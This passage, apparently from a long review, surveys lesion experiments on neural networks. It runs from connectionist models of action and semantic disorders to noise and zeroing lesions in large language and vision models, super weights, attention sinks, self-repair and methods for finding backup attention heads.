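The network receives a description of the object it is looking at and the object it is holding, and chooses an action, such as picking something up or looking at the spoon. The action changes its simulated surroundings, which provide the next input. Context units hold a copy of the hidden activations from the previous step, so the network can keep track of its place in the task. The network learned four 37-step ways of making coffee and two 20-step ways of making tea. Its attractors are paths rather than fixed states. After a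 small disturbance, later steps tend to bring the network back to the usual sequence.

Guest and colleagues trained 12 networks and tested each 500 times on each task for every kind of damage. For the mild lesions they did the following:

- activation noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 in the context units, drawn afresh at each step
- weight noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in the connections from the context units
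- severing 5% of those connections
- removing 5% of the context units
- scaling all the weights in the network except the biases.

The four kinds of damage other than scaling all produced the same pattern, with errors clustering at the boundaries between parts of the task. In making coffee, for example, networks tended to fail just after adding the coffee, sugar or cream. With mild to moderate damage, they mostly left out, repeated or inserted whole parts of the task. With severe damage, the steps within each part also became disorganised, and omissions became the most common error, at least in making coffee.

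Under all four of these kinds of damage, networks making coffee tended to leave out a part of the task, while networks making tea tended to insert a part that did not belong. Both errors occur because a damaged network can slip from one task into the other. The tasks are similar, except that coffee needs cream and tea does not. A network that slips into making tea while preparing coffee therefore omits the cream, and one that slips the other way adds cream to the tea.

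Any random disturbance of the context units' influence can cause this confusion, which would explain why the kind of damage mattered so little. Guest and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that differences between kinds of damage would reappear if the two tasks involved objects with very different numbers of features, such as animals and artefacts.

Networks with scaled-down weights made coffee without error as long as the weights kept at least 88% of their strength, and tea as long as they kept at least 49%. Below those limits, they omitted parts of the task but, unlike networks with other lesions, made no other kind of error. The other lesions can produce a range of mistakes because they disturb the network at random, while scaling adds no random variation. But Guest and colleagues scaled the weights of the whole network and confined the other lesions to the context units and their connections,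 so the location of the damage could partly explain the difference. Scaling only the connections from the context units would have tested this.

The errors also reflect the small number of tasks used in training. Botvinick and Plaut had argued that the network's frequent omissions in coffee making matched the behavior of patients, some of whom leave out many steps. Guest and colleagues expect that a network trained on many more tasks would have more opportunities to insert actions from the wrong task, so insertions might become more common than omissions.

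### From kinds of damage to kinds of disease

Across these studies, the pattern of deficits depends on the lesion, the architecture and the training items together. Reproducing a patient's errors in a model does not by itself show which of the three is responsible, though modellers usually attribute the errors to the architecture. Identifying the cause requires changing one element at a time, as Guest and colleagues did with the training items in the hub-and-spoke model. They knew of only two earlier studies that had done this systematically, Plaut and Shallice (1993) and Bullinaria and Chater (1995).

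This makes it risky to match each kind of damage with a disease. Ueno and colleagues did so in 2011 in a model of language called Lichtheim 2. They severed connections to represent damage to white matter, the brain's long-distance fibres, and added weight noise to represent damage to grey matter, which contains most of the cell bodies. They applied both lesions at once because most of the relevant patients have both kinds of injury. Ueno and colleagues did not examine whether their results depended on this match, and Guest and colleagues found no support for it in the models they surveyed, though it has an obvious appeal because fibres are connections.

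Modellers have used different kinds of damage to simulate the same disease. To model Alzheimer's disease, Tippett and Farah removed units, while Horn and colleagues removed connections. Bullinaria recommends modelling Alzheimer's with diffuse damage, such as scaling all the weights or adding noise to them, and strokes with focal damage, such as removing neighbouring units or connections.

The clinical evidence is mixed as well. Action disorganisation syndrome can follow head injury, stroke or carbon monoxide poisoning, and its form seems to depend more on the site of the damage than on the cause. This agrees with the tea and coffee model, where four kinds of damage had the same effect. Cipolotti and colleagues argued in 2015 that site also matters more than cause for frontal lobe damage in general. But frontal deficits are hard to define, and loose definitions could hide differences in the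 effects of different causes.

A match between a lesion and a disease would be more convincing if it held in many models. If weight noise reproduced the effects of grey-matter strokes in models of reading, naming and action, while severing connections reproduced only some of them, that would be good evidence that noise captures something about that injury. The published models show no such pattern, and successful ones use many different kinds of damage.

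Lambon Ralph and Rogers, two of the three researchers who proposed dimming and distortion, later adopted a different explanation. Their 2017 paper with Chen, *A unified model of human semantic knowledge and its disorders*, extended the hub-and-spoke model and attributed the contrast between semantic dementia and herpes encephalitis to damage in different pathways, followed by selective relearning. Relearning could plausibly explain the difference because herpes encephalitis is an acute illness that survivors can partly recover from, while semantic dementia keeps getting worse.

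Relearning also makes the effects of a lesion harder to interpret. Bullinaria and Chater found in 1993 that retraining a damaged network with few spare units could create, remove or even reverse a dissociation. Networks with many spare units recovered completely and showed no dissociation after retraining. A model that relies on relearning therefore needs to be tested with several network sizes, amounts of retraining and kinds of damage.

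## Lesion experiments on large vision and language models

Most of the simulations of brain injury used networks with no more than a few hundred units. The performance of networks with millions or billions of weights also declines gradually on average, but it depends heavily on where the damage is. It is less clear whether the kind of damage matters, because few experiments have varied it while keeping the location and severity the same.

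### Image networks

For *Modeling cognitive deficits following neurodegenerative diseases and traumatic brain injuries*, a team at the University of Washington set random weights to zero in three image networks. One read handwritten digits, one sorted photographs of objects into a thousand classes, and one judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The team fitted an S-shaped curve to each network's average accuracy. The last column of this table, calculated from those curves, gives the range of severities over which accuracy falls from 90% to 10% of its full height above guessing:

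| Network | Weights | Share zeroed at the middle of the fall | Length of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 83,000 | 38% | 56 points |
| Objects | 61 million | 12% | 34 points |
| Faces | 134 million | 58% | 15 points |

The largest network withstood damage longest and then failed most abruptly. This may be partly due to its scoring rule, which counts two faces as the same person if the distance between their codes is below a fixed limit. Damage shrinks all the distances, so eventually every pair counts as a match.

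With light damage, the object network's mistakes resembled the right answer. For example, it labelled a green pepper as a Granny Smith apple or a tennis ball. With heavier damage, it labelled the pepper as a hair slide.

The team also compared kinds of damage in the digit network, after removing its weakest 69% of weights to reduce its spare capacity. Zeroing weights did the most harm. Halving them did much less, as did a filter that weakened strong weights more than weak ones and added a little noise. But halving a weight is a smaller change than zeroing it, so it should do less harm when the same percentage of weights is damaged. By the arithmetic for a single unit, halving 40% of the weights lowers the mean input as much as zeroing 20% of them, with a random error about 60% as large. Some of the difference would therefore probably remain if both kinds of damage lowered the mean input equally,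 but the experiment did not test this.

### Noise in a picture-naming model

*Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* is the most extensive lesion study of a large model so far. A team at the University of South Carolina damaged LLaVA 1.6, an open model that answers questions about images. The model's vision network, which the team left intact, passes each picture to a language model with 13 billion weights and 40 layers.

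The language model is a transformer, the standard design for such models. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. Both read from a running total called the residual stream and add their output to it, so each layer's output is available to all later layers. In LLaVA, the stream has 5,120 numbers, here called channels, at each position.

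Each lesion affected one layer. The team randomly selected between 10% and 100% of the layer's channels and applied multiplicative noise to all their weights. They tested ten channel percentages and ten noise levels in each of 40 layers, for a total of 4,000 settings, and ran each setting 50 times with different random draws. They tested the damaged models on 158 pictures that the intact model had named correctly.

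Severity here is the standard deviation of the noise multiplied by the share of channels it affects. Correct naming fell from 96.5% at the lowest severity to 0.6% at the highest. It crossed 50% at a severity of 0.73, for example noise with a standard deviation of 1.46 in half the channels.

This decline is an average over 40 layers, and the layers differed greatly. Over all shares and noise levels, mean accuracy was 20.2% with damage to the first layer (layer 0) and 71.9% with damage to the last (layer 39). Damage to layers 0–9 quickly led to non-words or no answer. With damage to layers 30–39, the answers changed gradually from correct names to words with related meanings and then to non-words. Part of the overall curve's smoothness comes from averaging layers that tolerate different amounts of damage, as it would with ten networks that each fail at a different severity.

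The decline was also less gradual with 80% of the channels affected than with 50%. As the team raised the noise level, correct naming fell faster and fewer intermediate errors appeared. This is partly because each increase in the noise level adds more to the total severity when it applies to more channels.

#### Matching individual patients

The team then compared the lesioned model with 278 people who had aphasia after a stroke. Each person had named 175 pictures, and the team sorted the responses into correct answers and six kinds of error. A lesion matched a patient if at least six of the seven counts agreed within a tolerance based on how much people's scores change when they take the test twice.

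For 97.8% of patients, at least one lesion matched. How impressive this is depends on the size of the search:

| Lesion compared with each patient | Patients matched |
|---|---|
| Best of all 4,000 settings and 50 draws | 97.8% |
| Median draw at the patient's best setting | 55.8% |
| Best of five random settings | 34.9% |
| Best of five artificial error profiles | 25.8% |
| One random setting | 13.4% |

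If only one setting in a thousand matched a particular patient, 4,000 independent attempts would still produce at least one match 98% of the time. The settings are not independent, but the figure of 97.8% is mainly evidence that the lesioned models produce a wide enough range of error profiles to cover most patients. The tolerance is also wide for some types of error. For non-words it is about 23 responses, and the average patient produced 14, so a model that produced no non-words would still match that patient on this type of error.

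The artificial profiles were meant to test whether the model reproduces combinations of errors or just plausible numbers of each. According to the article's main text, the team drew each count independently, which destroys any relation between the errors, but according to the supplement, the team drew all the counts from a distribution that preserves their correlations. The first account must be correct for the gap between 25.8% and 34.9% to show that combinations matter. The gap also disappears when a match requires only five counts out of seven. A search through an equally large number of artificial profiles would have been a better control for the 97.8% figure.

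A good match does not show where the damage is. One patient's profile matched both a lesion of layer 34 with noise in 30% of the channels and a lesion of layer 10 with weaker noise in 10% of the channels. The choice of channels also did not matter much. When the team damaged the channels most involved in naming, 58.3% of patients matched at the median draw, compared with 59.4% when it damaged random channels.

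The lesioned model clearly failed to reproduce one kind of error, which is saying a real word that sounds like the target. Patients for whom this is the main error make it on about 38% of pictures, but it never exceeded 8.4% of the model's responses on average, even when the most susceptible layer was damaged. The team's explanation is that the model does not index words by sound, so damage produces non-words that resemble the target instead of real words that do. If so, the failure comes from the architecture, and another kind of damage would probably not correct it.

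#### Noise compared with zeroing

The supplement to *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* compares different kinds of damage applied to the same layers and shares of channels. In an earlier group of 81 patients, noise matched all seven counts for 36.5%, compared with 26.5% for a method the team calls ablation and 6.7% for one it calls zero perturbation. The team took these results as support for its preference for noise.

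However, ablation and zero perturbation both set the selected weights to zero, and the supplement describes their difference as mainly computational. Yet their results differ by 20 percentage points, twice the gap between noise and ablation. Some unreported difference in procedure must explain this, and it could also explain the advantage of noise. A search over zeroed weights also has fewer lesions to choose from, because there is no noise level to adjust. The comparison therefore does not settle whether the kind of damage changes the errors.

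### Zeroed weights in language models

*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* reports experiments in which a Stanford team damaged five models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, each with about a billion weights. Each lesion zeroed 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of one weight matrix in one layer. Attention has four such matrices. The query and key matrices determine which positions in the text a given position draws on, and the value and output matrices determine what it takes from them. The feed-forward network has three, called gate, up and down.

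The lesioned models answered 20 prompts, such as requests to describe a childhood memory or repeat a word. Another language model checked 112,426 answers for 21 symptoms from a test for aphasia in written text.

Attention and feed-forward lesions caused at least one symptom in similar shares of answers, 56.8% and 59.4% respectively. But the mix of symptoms differed, with more unclear, formulaic or off-topic answers after feed-forward lesions. All the lesions zeroed weights, so this difference is due to the location of the damage rather than its kind.

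The difference is also small. The distance between the two average profiles (the square root of the sum of squared differences in symptom rates) was 3.7 percentage points, about the same as the effect of one step up the severity scale. When the team removed whole matrices, the distance was 8.1 points. The team also tested whether a classifier could use the profile of a single lesion to tell if it was in attention or the feed-forward network. On models not used in training, the classifier was right only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

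#### Was it only a difference in severity?

The same percentage of weights is a much larger number in the feed-forward matrices than in the attention matrices. In the first 13 layers of the Gemma model, the key matrices have 3.8 million weights in total and the gate matrices have 103.5 million. The Stanford team therefore also paired each of 96 feed-forward lesions with an attention lesion in the same layer, chosen to change the model's next-word predictions by nearly the same amount. The profiles in a typical pair still differed by about 28 points. Pairing lesions by how much they changed the model's final internal state gave the same result.

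These 28 points are not directly comparable with the earlier 3.7, which is a distance between averages over many lesions. A single lesion's profile is based on 20 prompts, so one answer can change a symptom rate by 5 points, and two lesions of the same matrix may have quite different profiles. In a smaller check with 75% of the weights zeroed, two random selections of weights in the same matrix produced profiles that differed by 13.5 points on average, while lesions of the key matrix differed from lesions of feed-forward matrices by 17.3. The matched comparison needed pairs of attention lesions as a baseline.

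Two other comparisons are more convincing. When the team matched lesions on answer length or number of symptoms, the average profiles still differed by 3.3 and 4.6 points, respectively. The location of the damage therefore probably affects the symptom profile, but only slightly.

The arrangement of the damage had a much larger effect in the Gemma model. Removing all the key weights from the first 13 layers shortened its answers by about 90%, and removing all the gate weights shortened them by 96%. Zeroing the same numbers of weights at random did not shorten them. In Ruppin and Reggia's memory network, by contrast, scattered damage always did more harm than a single focal lesion of the same size. The results probably differ because removing every key weight from a layer disables a whole operation, whereas scattered damage removes a small share of the weights from many operations.

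#### Zeros and averages

Zero might be an unnatural value for a missing weight, so the Stanford team also tried replacing weights in the Gemma model with the average weight of their matrix. The results were similar, but this was a weak test because the average was so close to zero that the two lesions were almost identical. Overall, the replacement values were only 0.2% as large as the weights they replaced.

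Replacing each weight with the average of its row or column changed the answers more, although these averages were still only 2.5% and 5% as large as the original weights. The differences between key and feed-forward lesions in simple features of the text then only loosely resembled those under zeroing, with a similarity of about 0.4, where 1 means identical. This sensitivity may be explained by the model always choosing the most likely next word. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny change can switch which one the model chooses, and all the text after it may then differ.

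#### Depth and size

Early layers mattered most in both the noise and zeroing experiments. The Stanford team found that lesions in the last 30% of the layers had almost no effect. Symptoms affecting grammar and meaning were most common after damage to early layers, while false starts and sound-like errors peaked when the damage was around 60% of the way through the network.

Larger models needed more damage before they showed symptoms. In a model with 3 billion weights, zeroing 75% of the gate weights in layer 7 lowered accuracy on a grammar test by 52.5 points, but the same lesion of the key or up weights in that layer had little effect. In a model with 7 billion weights, no lesion of a single layer produced detectable symptoms. Zeroing a quarter of the gate weights in several layers at once caused repetition loops in 41% of answers, compared with 2% for the key weights.

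The language model in LLaVA is nearly twice as large as the 7-billion-weight model, yet noise in a single layer could ruin its naming. One plausible reason is the kind of damage. A silenced part of a layer adds nothing to the residual stream and leaves the contributions of all the other layers in place, whereas a part with noisy weights adds random values that pass to every later layer. But the noise in LLaVA affected all the matrices in a layer instead of one, and the tasks were different, so comparing the two experiments cannot isolate the effect of the kind of damage.

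#### Comparison with human aphasia

The lesioned models did not resemble people with aphasia. The Stanford team compared them with 6,000 human responses from AphasiaBank, a collection of recorded interviews, mostly from people with aphasia. The meaning was unclear in 45.2% of the human responses and 14.4% of the models' answers. Signs of difficulty finding words appeared in 22.2% of the human responses and 0.3% of the models' answers, and repetition loops appeared in 10.9% of the human responses and 43.4% of the models' answers. Symptoms also tended to occur together in people but not in the models. Of 306 human texts that experts had scored, 50 fitted the template of a classical type of aphasia, while none of 255 model texts did.

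Much of this mismatch existed before the damage. On prompts asking for free text, repetitive, formulaic and off-topic answers had an average rate of 32.3% in the intact models and 33.4% in the lesioned ones, and symptoms of meaning did not increase. These averages therefore reflect the effects of lesions less than they reflect how small models write when they always choose the most likely next word.

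The two teams selected lesions differently, which helps to reconcile this result with the close matches in LLaVA. The South Carolina team looked for the lesion that best matched each patient, which exaggerates the resemblance. The Stanford team averaged over all its lesions, including many that had little effect, which could hide a resemblance that appears only after more effective lesions.

### Silencing units and overwriting them

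In *Bridging Brains and Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) overwrote weights with random values instead of zeroing them because injured regions of the brain often remain active although they no longer work properly. Random values of an arbitrary size might make the whole network unstable, so they drew the new weights from the range that programmers commonly use to initialise an untrained network, between −a and +a, where a = √(6/(n + m)) for a part with n inputs and m outputs. This range keeps the damaged part's signals at roughly their normal size.

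The same group's *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* describes both silencing and overwriting, so it could have compared these two kinds of damage in the same places. The group damaged two related models, OLMo and OLMoE. OLMo has an ordinary feed-forward network in each of its 16 layers. OLMoE instead has 64 smaller networks per layer, called experts, and sends each word or piece of a word to eight of them.

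To choose what to damage, the group trained the models further on transcripts from people with either Broca's aphasia, which makes speech halting and ungrammatical, or Wernicke's aphasia, which leaves speech fluent but making little sense. It ranked experts in OLMoE and feed-forward units in OLMo by how much they contributed to this training, then damaged up to the top 2% (about 20 experts in OLMoE) in the original models.

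Scores on a text version of a clinical aphasia test fell gradually as the share of damaged units grew. Targeted lesions did more harm than random lesions of the same size. In OLMoE, scores fell faster when units linked to Wernicke's aphasia were lesioned than when units linked to Broca's were, while in OLMo the scores for the two kinds of lesion converged.

The published scores cover only overwriting, so they do not show whether silencing and overwriting have different effects. They also provide little information about deficit profiles. The test has separate parts for spontaneous speech, comprehension, repetition and naming, but the results give only a total score, so readers cannot tell a difference in profile from a difference in severity.

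The evidence about symptom profiles comes from replies to one question, "How are you today?" After a lesion of its Broca-linked experts, OLMoE answered only "Yes". After a lesion of its Wernicke-linked units, OLMo replied that the questioner was not an AI model. These replies fit the usual descriptions of Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia, but one question is too little to establish that the profiles differ.

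Targeted lesions may also have an advantage over random ones because they damage experts that the model uses more. The ranking adds up each weight's influence over the course of training, so experts that handle many words should rank high whatever those words are. A random selection will include experts that the model seldom uses. A fairer control would damage experts that are used just as often but have no link to aphasia.

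### A few weights that can wreck a model

In lesion experiments, random or widespread damage usually has to be substantial before a large model fails. But in 2024 Yu and colleagues found individual weights whose removal ruins a language model, which they called super weights.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test by zeroing the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed. They measured perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty as a number of equally likely next words. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, so the model could hardly predict text. In OLMo-1B it rose 3,663-fold, and three other models also collapsed.

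The choice of score again affects how bad the damage looks. OLMo-1B's accuracy on four-choice science questions fell from 61% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. OLMo-7B's fell only from 73% to 61%, because a model that can no longer write may still rank the right answer above three wrong ones.

*BERT Busters* (2021) reports that zeroing 24 parameters in RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, raised its loss, a measure of its prediction errors, almost fourfold. These parameters scale and shift one channel in each of the model's 12 layers. Zeroing 24 randomly chosen parameters of the same type had almost no effect.

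#### Gradual averages and single points of failure

Random lesions can miss such weights. Suppose a model collapses if it loses any one of three critical weights but is unharmed by losing any others. If a share q of its connections is cut at random, the model still works with probability (1 − q)³, which is 97% when q is 1%, 73% when q is 10% and 34% when q is 30%. Average performance over many lesions would therefore decline smoothly as q increased, even though each lesion either ruined the model or did nothing.

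Critical weights also make the kind of damage matter more, because when so much depends on one weight, a lesion's effect depends on more than the mean and variance of the damage. Scaling combined with multiplicative noise can match the mean and variance of severing 20% of a unit's connections, but it affects a single critical weight very differently. Severing removes the weight completely in 20% of cases and leaves it untouched in the rest, while scaling and noise change it in every case but cancel or reverse it in only about 2%.

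Removing the smallest weights first, as is usually advised, avoids this danger up to a point. According to earlier work that Subramanian and colleagues cite, 30–50% of the weights in large pretrained models can be removed in this order without retraining. Beyond a sharp threshold, performance collapses quickly.

#### Why so much depends on them

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes how large weights in the gate and up matrices of an early layer produce an extremely high activation in a hidden unit of the feed-forward network. Large weights in the down matrix pass this activation to a few channels of the residual stream, where it persists until the last few layers. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) traces one such unit, number 7890, which becomes active at the start of a text and is inactive afterwards. Most of its outgoing weights are close to zero,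 but a few large ones pass its activation to particular channels.

Attention in the later layers then concentrates on the position with the extreme values, which researchers call an attention sink. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that sinks control how much attention each position gives to the rest of the text. A position's attention shares must add up to one, so a larger share for the sink leaves less for everything else.

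Each position gets a score, and its share of attention is proportional to e raised to that score. In a made-up example, the sink scores 5 and 100 ordinary positions score 0, so the sink takes 60% of the attention and the others share 40%. If a lesion lowers the sink's score to 0, the ordinary positions share 99% and contribute about two and a half times as much as before. The same error could occur in many layers at once. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) also compares the extreme activations to biases, because they hardly vary with the input. Removing the weights that produce them would then take away a constant that the later layers learned to rely on.

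This may partly explain why damage to early layers is so harmful, since noise or zeroing there can disrupt the start of the chain. Neither the South Carolina team nor the Stanford team tested this by protecting the largest weights or activations from damage.

#### Differences between models

A weight's size alone does not make it critical. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the largest weights in five other models and found no measurable effect. They concluded that not every model has critical weights, but they may have missed some because they had not searched these models for the weights that produce extreme activations. In OLMo-1B, where they did search, the same nine weights produced the largest activations in all 1,000 text samples.

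The effect of removing a whole channel also varies between models. According to *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), removing the channel with the highest activation from LLaDA-8B made it repeat itself endlessly on every prompt. Removing the strongest channel from Llama-3.1-8B, a model of the same size, only slightly reduced its accuracy on a small set of mathematics problems. In LLaDA, one channel is up to five times as strong as the next, whereas in Llama the top five are similar in strength and the strongest one changes from layer to layer.

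Larger models may depend more on their outliers. *LegoLM* (2026) describes replacing every weight in a model with one of 128 shared values, which introduces a small error almost everywhere. Performance worsened by 23% in a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, by 80% in one with 354 million, and by more than a million per cent in Mistral-7B. Replacing only 99% of the weights and leaving the outliers unchanged worsened performance by less than 0.2% in all three models. Mistral-7B is also a newer design than GPT-2, so size may not be the only reason for the trend.

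## Backup components and the limits of removing one part at a time

Disabling a part of a language model that contributes heavily to a task sometimes barely reduces the model's performance on that task, even though zeroing a few weights can ruin the model. One reason is self-repair, in which later parts change their output and make up for some of the loss. This happens within the same forward pass, the single run from the input to the next word. The weights stay the same, so the model has not relearned anything.

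Most of the evidence comes from attention heads. Each attention layer contains several parallel heads. A head copies information from earlier positions in the text and adds it to the residual stream.

### Early evidence of backups

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 144 heads, completes sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. On average, it scored the correct name 3.56 higher than the other name.

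Three heads, which Wang and colleagues called name movers, copy the right name to the output. When the team disabled all three, the margin fell by only 5%, because eight other heads now supplied the name. Before the lesion, four of these backups had resembled name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had mainly copied the wrong name.

They suspected that dropout during training had taught the model to cope with missing parts. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-weight model trained without dropout, so self-repair does not require dropout. They disabled whole attention layers while the model completed factual statements. When the disabled layers were in the middle of the network, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the resulting drop in the correct word's score.

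In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) disabled one attention head at a time in several models running on ordinary text. They compared the head's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to the score of the correct next word, with how far that score fell when the head was disabled. Self-repair is the difference, so if the direct effect is 0.5 and the score falls by 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Repair was usually partial and varied widely from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the direct effect, so the prediction improved without the head.

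### Repair without a replacement

Some of this repair comes from normalisation, in which the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's overall size before computing its final scores. Disabling a head usually shrinks the stream, so the divisor shrinks too and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the correct word has a score of 15, of which the head supplies 0.5. Without the head, the score would be 14.5 with the same divisor, but if the divisor shrinks by 2%, the score is about 14.8. This recovers more than half of the loss, although no other part has changed its output.

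Rushing and Nanda put the contribution of normalisation at around 30%. In some places they describe this as a share of the repair, and in another as a share of the head's direct effect, which is what they used in their calculation. In the example with a direct effect of 0.5 and a repair of 0.3, 30% of the direct effect would be 0.15, which is half of the repair rather than 30% of it.

Repair can also come from parts that normally oppose the head. Suppose a head adds 1 to a word's score and a later unit, in response, subtracts 0.7. Disabling the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. The other 0.7 counts as self-repair, even though no other part has taken over the head's work. When McGrath and colleagues disabled attention in layer 23 of 32, they found that weaker opposition from feed-forward layers accounted for almost all of the self-repair. After damage to earlier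 layers, other attention layers contributed more.

Opposition of this kind is common in undamaged models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that layers in five of seven model families tend to reverse part of what the previous layer added. When the researchers subtracted one layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer often added something in the direction of the missing contribution instead of opposing it. GPT-2 does not show this pattern, so the pattern cannot explain its backup heads.

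*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) attributes apparent repair in the name task to opposition already present in the intact model. All seven heads that fit its rule relating responses to the size of an ablation were counterweights. Heads that do not fit the rule could still be true backups, and *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both backup and weakened opposition in the model Pythia-410M. As the experiment removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, the net contribution of backup heads rose, and the heads that normally suppress copied words lost almost all of their suppressing effect.

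### Two heads that each suffice

In the simplest case, a backup completely hides a part's importance. Suppose heads A and B can each produce the right answer alone. Disabling either one doesn't change the answer because the other still works, but disabling both makes the network fail at the task. An experimenter who tests one head at a time would conclude that neither matters.

When A is already disabled, the effect of disabling B is the performance without A minus the performance without both A and B. Here that is 1 − 0 = 1, whereas the effect of disabling B in the intact model is 0.

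Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the total drop in performance among the parts. The experimenter disables the parts one after another, in every possible order, and averages the drops recorded when each part is disabled. Suppose heads A and B can each cover for the other, so performance falls by 1 only once both are disabled. The drop is then 0 for whichever head is disabled first and 1 for the second. Each head goes first in one of the two orders, so each has a Shapley value of ½.

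| How the heads combine | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Effect of B with A disabled | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Each supplies half | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Both are necessary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ |

Shapley values correct the conclusion that neither head matters, but they are the same in all three rows. They show how much credit each head gets but not how the heads work together, which the conditional effect does show. Computing them exactly is impractical for GPT-2 small, whose 144 heads form about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations, so researchers have to sample. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) averages a unit's effect over many combinations of the others.

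Conditional effects can fail to reveal backups too. If a third head, C, is also sufficient, disabling B after A still does not reduce performance, and B's importance shows only when A and C are both disabled.

Disabling a second component after the first distinguishes a backup from a counterweight. In the earlier example, disabling the opposing unit after the head causes no further loss, because the unit is already inactive. If a backup had supplied the missing 0.7 instead, the self-repair would be the same, but disabling the backup after the head would cause a further loss of 0.7.

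When disabling two components together does more harm than the sum of disabling each alone, this may suggest that one backs up the other. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) disabled pairs of units in a small network that read handwritten digits. With one pair disabled, the network misread more than half of the sixes, though it had read those same images correctly with either unit disabled alone. They took such results as a sign of redundancy.

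But accuracy can behave this way without any backup. Suppose the network scores the right digit 3 points above its rival, and two units each add 2 points to that lead. Removing one unit leaves a lead of 1, so the answer is still correct, but removing both puts the right digit 1 point behind. Each removal lowers the lead by 2, so the two effects add up when measured on a graded score such as the lead.

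### Searching for backups

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, used the conditional effect to search for backup heads. The experimenter first specifies the main heads, here the three name movers. For each of the other 141 heads, the method measures how much disabling it changes the model's predictions, once in the intact model and once with the name movers already disabled. The head's score is the second measurement minus the first. A backup scores high because it matters more when the name movers are disabled. Heads that are irrelevant, or that matter equally in both conditions, score about zero.

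In their version of the task, disabling the name movers lowered the margin from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Disabling all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much harm as the total from disabling each one alone.

Gong and colleagues then calculated the probability that each method ranks a known backup above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing would score 0.5. Across four rules for replacing a disabled head's output, from zeros to random values, conditional co-ablation scored between 0.941 and 0.974, compared with 0.603 to 0.753 for ranking heads by single ablation.

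The test somewhat favours the method, because Wang and colleagues had also used a conditional test to identify the backups, measuring heads' direct influence after removing the name movers. The ranking is also less exact than its score of 0.941 suggests. With zeros as the replacement, its top eight contained only four of the eight known backups, although a random eight would contain fewer than one on average. Ranking heads by how closely their activity followed that of the name movers scored 0.93 without any lesion.

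Other checks support the method more strongly. Gong and colleagues found 16 other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage. When they used these as the main heads, the score for finding the backups fell to 0.40, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much damage their removal does. Holding normalisation fixed raised the original score from 0.941 to 0.983.

They also froze heads after removing the name movers, forcing each frozen head to give the same output as in the intact model. Freezing the known backups lowered the margin by a further 0.57, and freezing the method's top eight lowered it by 0.90. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with wide variation. Part of the repair therefore comes from changes in the selected heads' output. The evidence beyond this one set of backups is weaker. Over twelve tests with four kinds of head, the rank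 correlation between a head's score and the repair it carried averaged only 0.12.

### Lesions in a network whose algorithm is known

Networks trained on modular addition show how a network can tolerate lesions without duplicate parts or compensation by other parts. Modular addition wraps around, as on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 5 = 3. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) found that networks of several designs solve it by the same general method. Each unit's response rises and falls in a wave as the input numbers change, and units with the same frequency form a cluster. Each cluster supports a set of possible answers, and the right answer is the one where all the clusters' waves peak together.

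The network they lesioned worked with 91 numbers arranged in a circle, and three of its clusters had frequencies of 35, 25 and 8. In an idealised version, a cluster with frequency f scores each answer cos(2πfk/91), where k is the number of steps between that answer and the right one. The right answer gets 1 from each cluster, for a total of 3, and the next-highest answer gets 2.41. Removing any one cluster leaves the right answer in first place but shrinks its lead from 0.59 to between 0.03 and 0.17. If only the cluster with frequency 35 remains, the right answer ties with six others, because that cluster's wave repeats every 13 numbers.

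McCracken and colleagues damaged one cluster at a time in a single trained network. They multiplied every weight attached to the cluster's units by eˢ, with s drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. The loss stayed stable up to a standard deviation of 0.225. Damage at this level is fairly mild. It typically changes a weight by about a fifth, never reverses its sign, and lowers the signal-to-noise ratio of a unit's input about as much as severing 5% of the unit's connections.

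The effect of removing units varied widely between clusters. Two clusters had only four units each, all of which combined several frequencies, and removing either cluster completely hardly changed accuracy. Units of this kind appear in only about a quarter of trained networks, so the task does not require them. But in this network they may still have contributed something that another cluster also supplied. One of the small clusters responded partly to frequency 35, which also had its own larger cluster. Only removing both together would show whether one compensated for the loss of the other.

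### What a harmless lesion can mean

When removing part A does little harm, there are at least four possible explanations. Joint lesions distinguish most of them, and freezing the remaining parts at their intact output helps with the rest:

| Explanation | Removing A together with other parts | Freezing the other parts after removing A |
|---|---|---|
| A has copies | Little harm until too few copies remain, then heavy loss | No further loss |
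| Another part compensates | Heavy loss if that part goes too | Further loss |
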